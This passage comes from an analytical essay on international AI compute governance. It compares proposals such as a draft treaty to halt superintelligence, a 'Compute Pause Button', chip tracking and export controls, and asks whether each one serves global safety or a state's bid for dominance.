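If W is 1.5, keeping the agreement is worth more than breaking it once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 11 per cent. If W is 3, the chance has to exceed 56 per cent. A government that signed while it thought catastrophe fairly unlikely would therefore show that it didn't place an enormous value on winning.

### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

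The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict the United States the most. It bans training above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present at the data centre and agree in writing. An American company could need a Chinese inspector's signature before training a medium-sized model, which a government seeking dominance would be unlikely to accept. The draft lists the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks.

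An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would decide by consensus. Each could veto the technical body that runs the agreement. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a compute limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else. So the draft points to safety on all four tests, at least between the two largest powers.

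Other countries would have much less say. They could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. If other measures fail, the agreement also allows military action against a country trying to build superintelligence. The United States and China could threaten most countries with this far more easily than they could threaten each other. An official in Brazil might reasonably conclude that the agreement had replaced one dominant state with two.

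The draft could also preserve an American advantage in chipmaking. The United States could veto sales of manufacturing equipment to China, and the agreement would restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them. Scher and colleagues have a sound reason to be stricter about equipment, since a chip is useful for a few years but a factory could keep supplying a country with chips long after that country left the agreement. Still, a government trying to hold back a rival's chip industry would want the same clause.

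### The Pause Button

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ananthi Al Ramiah and seven co-authors propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. The plan combines limits built into chips, a system for tracking chips and their users, and legal rules such as export controls and production quotas. Experts would revise the limit as algorithms improved, using tests of what models could do with less compute.

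A worldwide limit on training compute points to safety on the first and third tests. The result of the test of who decides depends on how states carry out the plan. Al Ramiah and colleagues separate writing the rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, and want verification to be independent. But one government could do all three jobs through different agencies, and its rivals would have little reason to trust the result. The exchange test is uninformative because a limit that applies to everyone leaves less to bargain over.

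### What happens when a government takes only some of the parts

A legislature doesn't have to accept or reject one of these plans as a whole. It can take the useful parts and leave the expensive ones, and the useful parts for a state seeking dominance are easy to identify:

| Part of a proposal | Would a state seeking dominance want it alone? |
|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | Yes, because they make it harder for a rival to smuggle chips |
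| Denial of chips to outsiders | Yes, especially if the state decides who is an outsider |
| Remote locks | Yes, if it holds the key |
| Limits on training at home | No |
| Certification that a rival can earn | No |
| Benefit-sharing | Only if it spreads the state's own products |
| Rule changes that need a rival's signature | No |

A government that took the first three would be running an ordinary export control with better enforcement, even if it truthfully said that they came from papers about preventing catastrophe.

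Al Ramiah and colleagues say their three-part plan may fail if any part is removed. They are right that a compute limit is hard to enforce without tracking. But a government could keep all three parts and apply them only to other countries. It could build compute limits into exported chips, track foreign buyers and pass an export law, while its own laboratories trained whatever they liked.

The order of adoption creates a similar problem. Belfield's agreement has four phases. Governments would first give chips unique identities and record who owns them, which he thinks could start with reports from just six companies. They would then audit the sellers, and later require security features on the chips. Access would depend on a country's safety rules only in the last phase. He writes that policymakers needn't commit to that phase soon, because stronger export controls preserve the option. But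 a government could stop after the third phase and already have everything it needed to shut out a rival.

Tracking is a reasonable first step because nobody can verify a limit on chips without knowing where they are. But the first stage of a sincere safety policy can look the same as a complete dominance policy, so the best evidence of a policy's purpose is whether the next stage has a deadline and what happens if the government misses it.

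Some of the immediate steps that Scher and colleagues recommend would suit a state seeking dominance, such as tracking chips and keeping the advanced supply chain in a small group of countries. Others would require cooperation, such as working with China on standards for open models and sharing the locations of large data centres with other countries that have advanced AI. If a government made steady progress on the first group while neglecting the second, that would be evidence that it was putting dominance ahead of safety.

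American policy already has examples of this kind of selection. The Chip Security Act would track exported chips without limiting training at home, and the November 2026 repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule dropped the terms for partner countries but kept the rule's worldwide reach. Both cases show that officials can pursue the restrictive parts without the concessions, though neither proves that they were borrowing from an academic plan.

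### Drafting that would tie the parts together

A legislature that wanted the whole package could make the parts harder to separate:

- The law could set one compute limit and use it for both domestic and foreign developers, so that officials couldn't relax it for their own companies alone.
- Location checks on exported chips could begin on the same day as reporting by domestic data centres of the same size.
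- Any buyer that an independent body had certified could have a right to a licence, which officials could refuse only with that body's agreement.
- Rich members could pay into the benefit-sharing fund before the restrictions on outsiders took effect.
- Chipmakers could ship the same security firmware at home and abroad, with changes to its rules requiring signatures from several states.

The firmware would be the hardest to undo, because chips already in use would reject a rule signed only by the US government. A new president could quickly stop enforcing a law.

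A clause that ended the export restrictions if the legislature repealed the domestic limits could backfire. A chipmaker that wanted to sell to China and a laboratory that wanted to be free of the domestic limits would both gain from repeal, and could lobby for it together. If they succeeded, the public would lose both protections.

A safer clause would apply the foreign limit at home whenever the domestic one lapsed. For instance, if foreign buyers needed permission for training runs above 10²⁴ operations, American laboratories would need it as well until Congress passed a replacement. Congress could repeal this clause too, but it would have to exempt American companies openly.

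Safety researchers could make their support depend on such clauses. Someone who endorses location checks because they would help verify a treaty could ask for domestic reporting in the same bill. If the sponsors refused even though reporting would add little burden and wouldn't weaken the tracking, that would be better evidence of their purpose than the bill's title.

### How the authors answer the charge of entrenching American power

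The most common defence is that the controls already exist. Belfield accepts that critics may find his agreement arrogant and object that it limits which countries can have advanced chips. But he argues that export controls have strong bipartisan support in the US and will continue anyway, so a path to certification would improve on them. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that governments convinced of the danger will impose some form of oversight, which the pair's devices could make more private and more multilateral.

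This is a reasonable defence of the complete proposals. It is weaker for the early stages, which could strengthen the existing controls years before making them any fairer. A critic of American power could consistently support certification but oppose the registry that comes first.

O'Keefe openly wants the United States and its allies to lead. He answers the charge of seeking dominance by proposing to offer other countries worthwhile benefits. He acknowledges that the benefits offered under the nuclear regime have disappointed many people in the Global South, and he wants the recipient countries to help design the whole package from the beginning. His answer would be stronger if those countries could also vote on the export controls, because otherwise the leading states could reduce the benefits once everyone depended on their chips.

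Scher and colleagues defend their two-member council by saying that it reflects who has power over AI today, and they allow it to grow. A small council can also act quickly. These points are reasonable, but they give the United States and China more reason to accept the agreement than they give anyone else.

The charge is most serious for countries that import all their chips. Under the rules that Aarne and Petrie describe, a state with its own chip industry could gradually leave by making chips without the security processors. An importer couldn't do this, and if it hadn't signed the rules, it would also have no veto over them. Aarne and Petrie suggest guaranteeing a minimum level of computing that no later rule could take away, including small clusters and models that the authorities had already approved as safe. A hospital in Kenya could then keep using an approved diagnostic model even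 if its government quarrelled with Washington.

They also mention spreading the supply chain so that no country or bloc could make advanced chips alone. This would protect importers better than a promise, because the United States would depend on other countries as much as they depended on it. A state seeking dominance would give up a great deal by taking this step, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise the opposite, building more chip factories at home.

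### The proposals against the tests

These verdicts assume that a government adopts the whole proposal, except in the row on devices for exports only.

| Proposal | Restricts own developers | Outside check | Trigger tied to danger | Access for commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Safety | Safety, weakly | Safety | Safety for most states, undecided for China |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Safety | Uninformative if only US allies run the agency | Safety | Safety, but for China only if the agency certifies non-members |
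| US-led allied project | Dominance or a lead | Dominance or a lead | Dominance or a lead | Dominance or a lead |
| Superintelligence Strategy | Safety | Uninformative | Safety, weakly | Uninformative |
| Hardware guarantees on all new data-centre chips | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| The same devices on exports only | Dominance or a lead | Dominance or a lead, weakly | Uninformative | Uninformative |
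| Draft agreement to halt superintelligence | Safety | Safety between the US and China, weak for others | Safety | Safety |
| Pause Button | Safety | Depends on who verifies | Safety | Uninformative |
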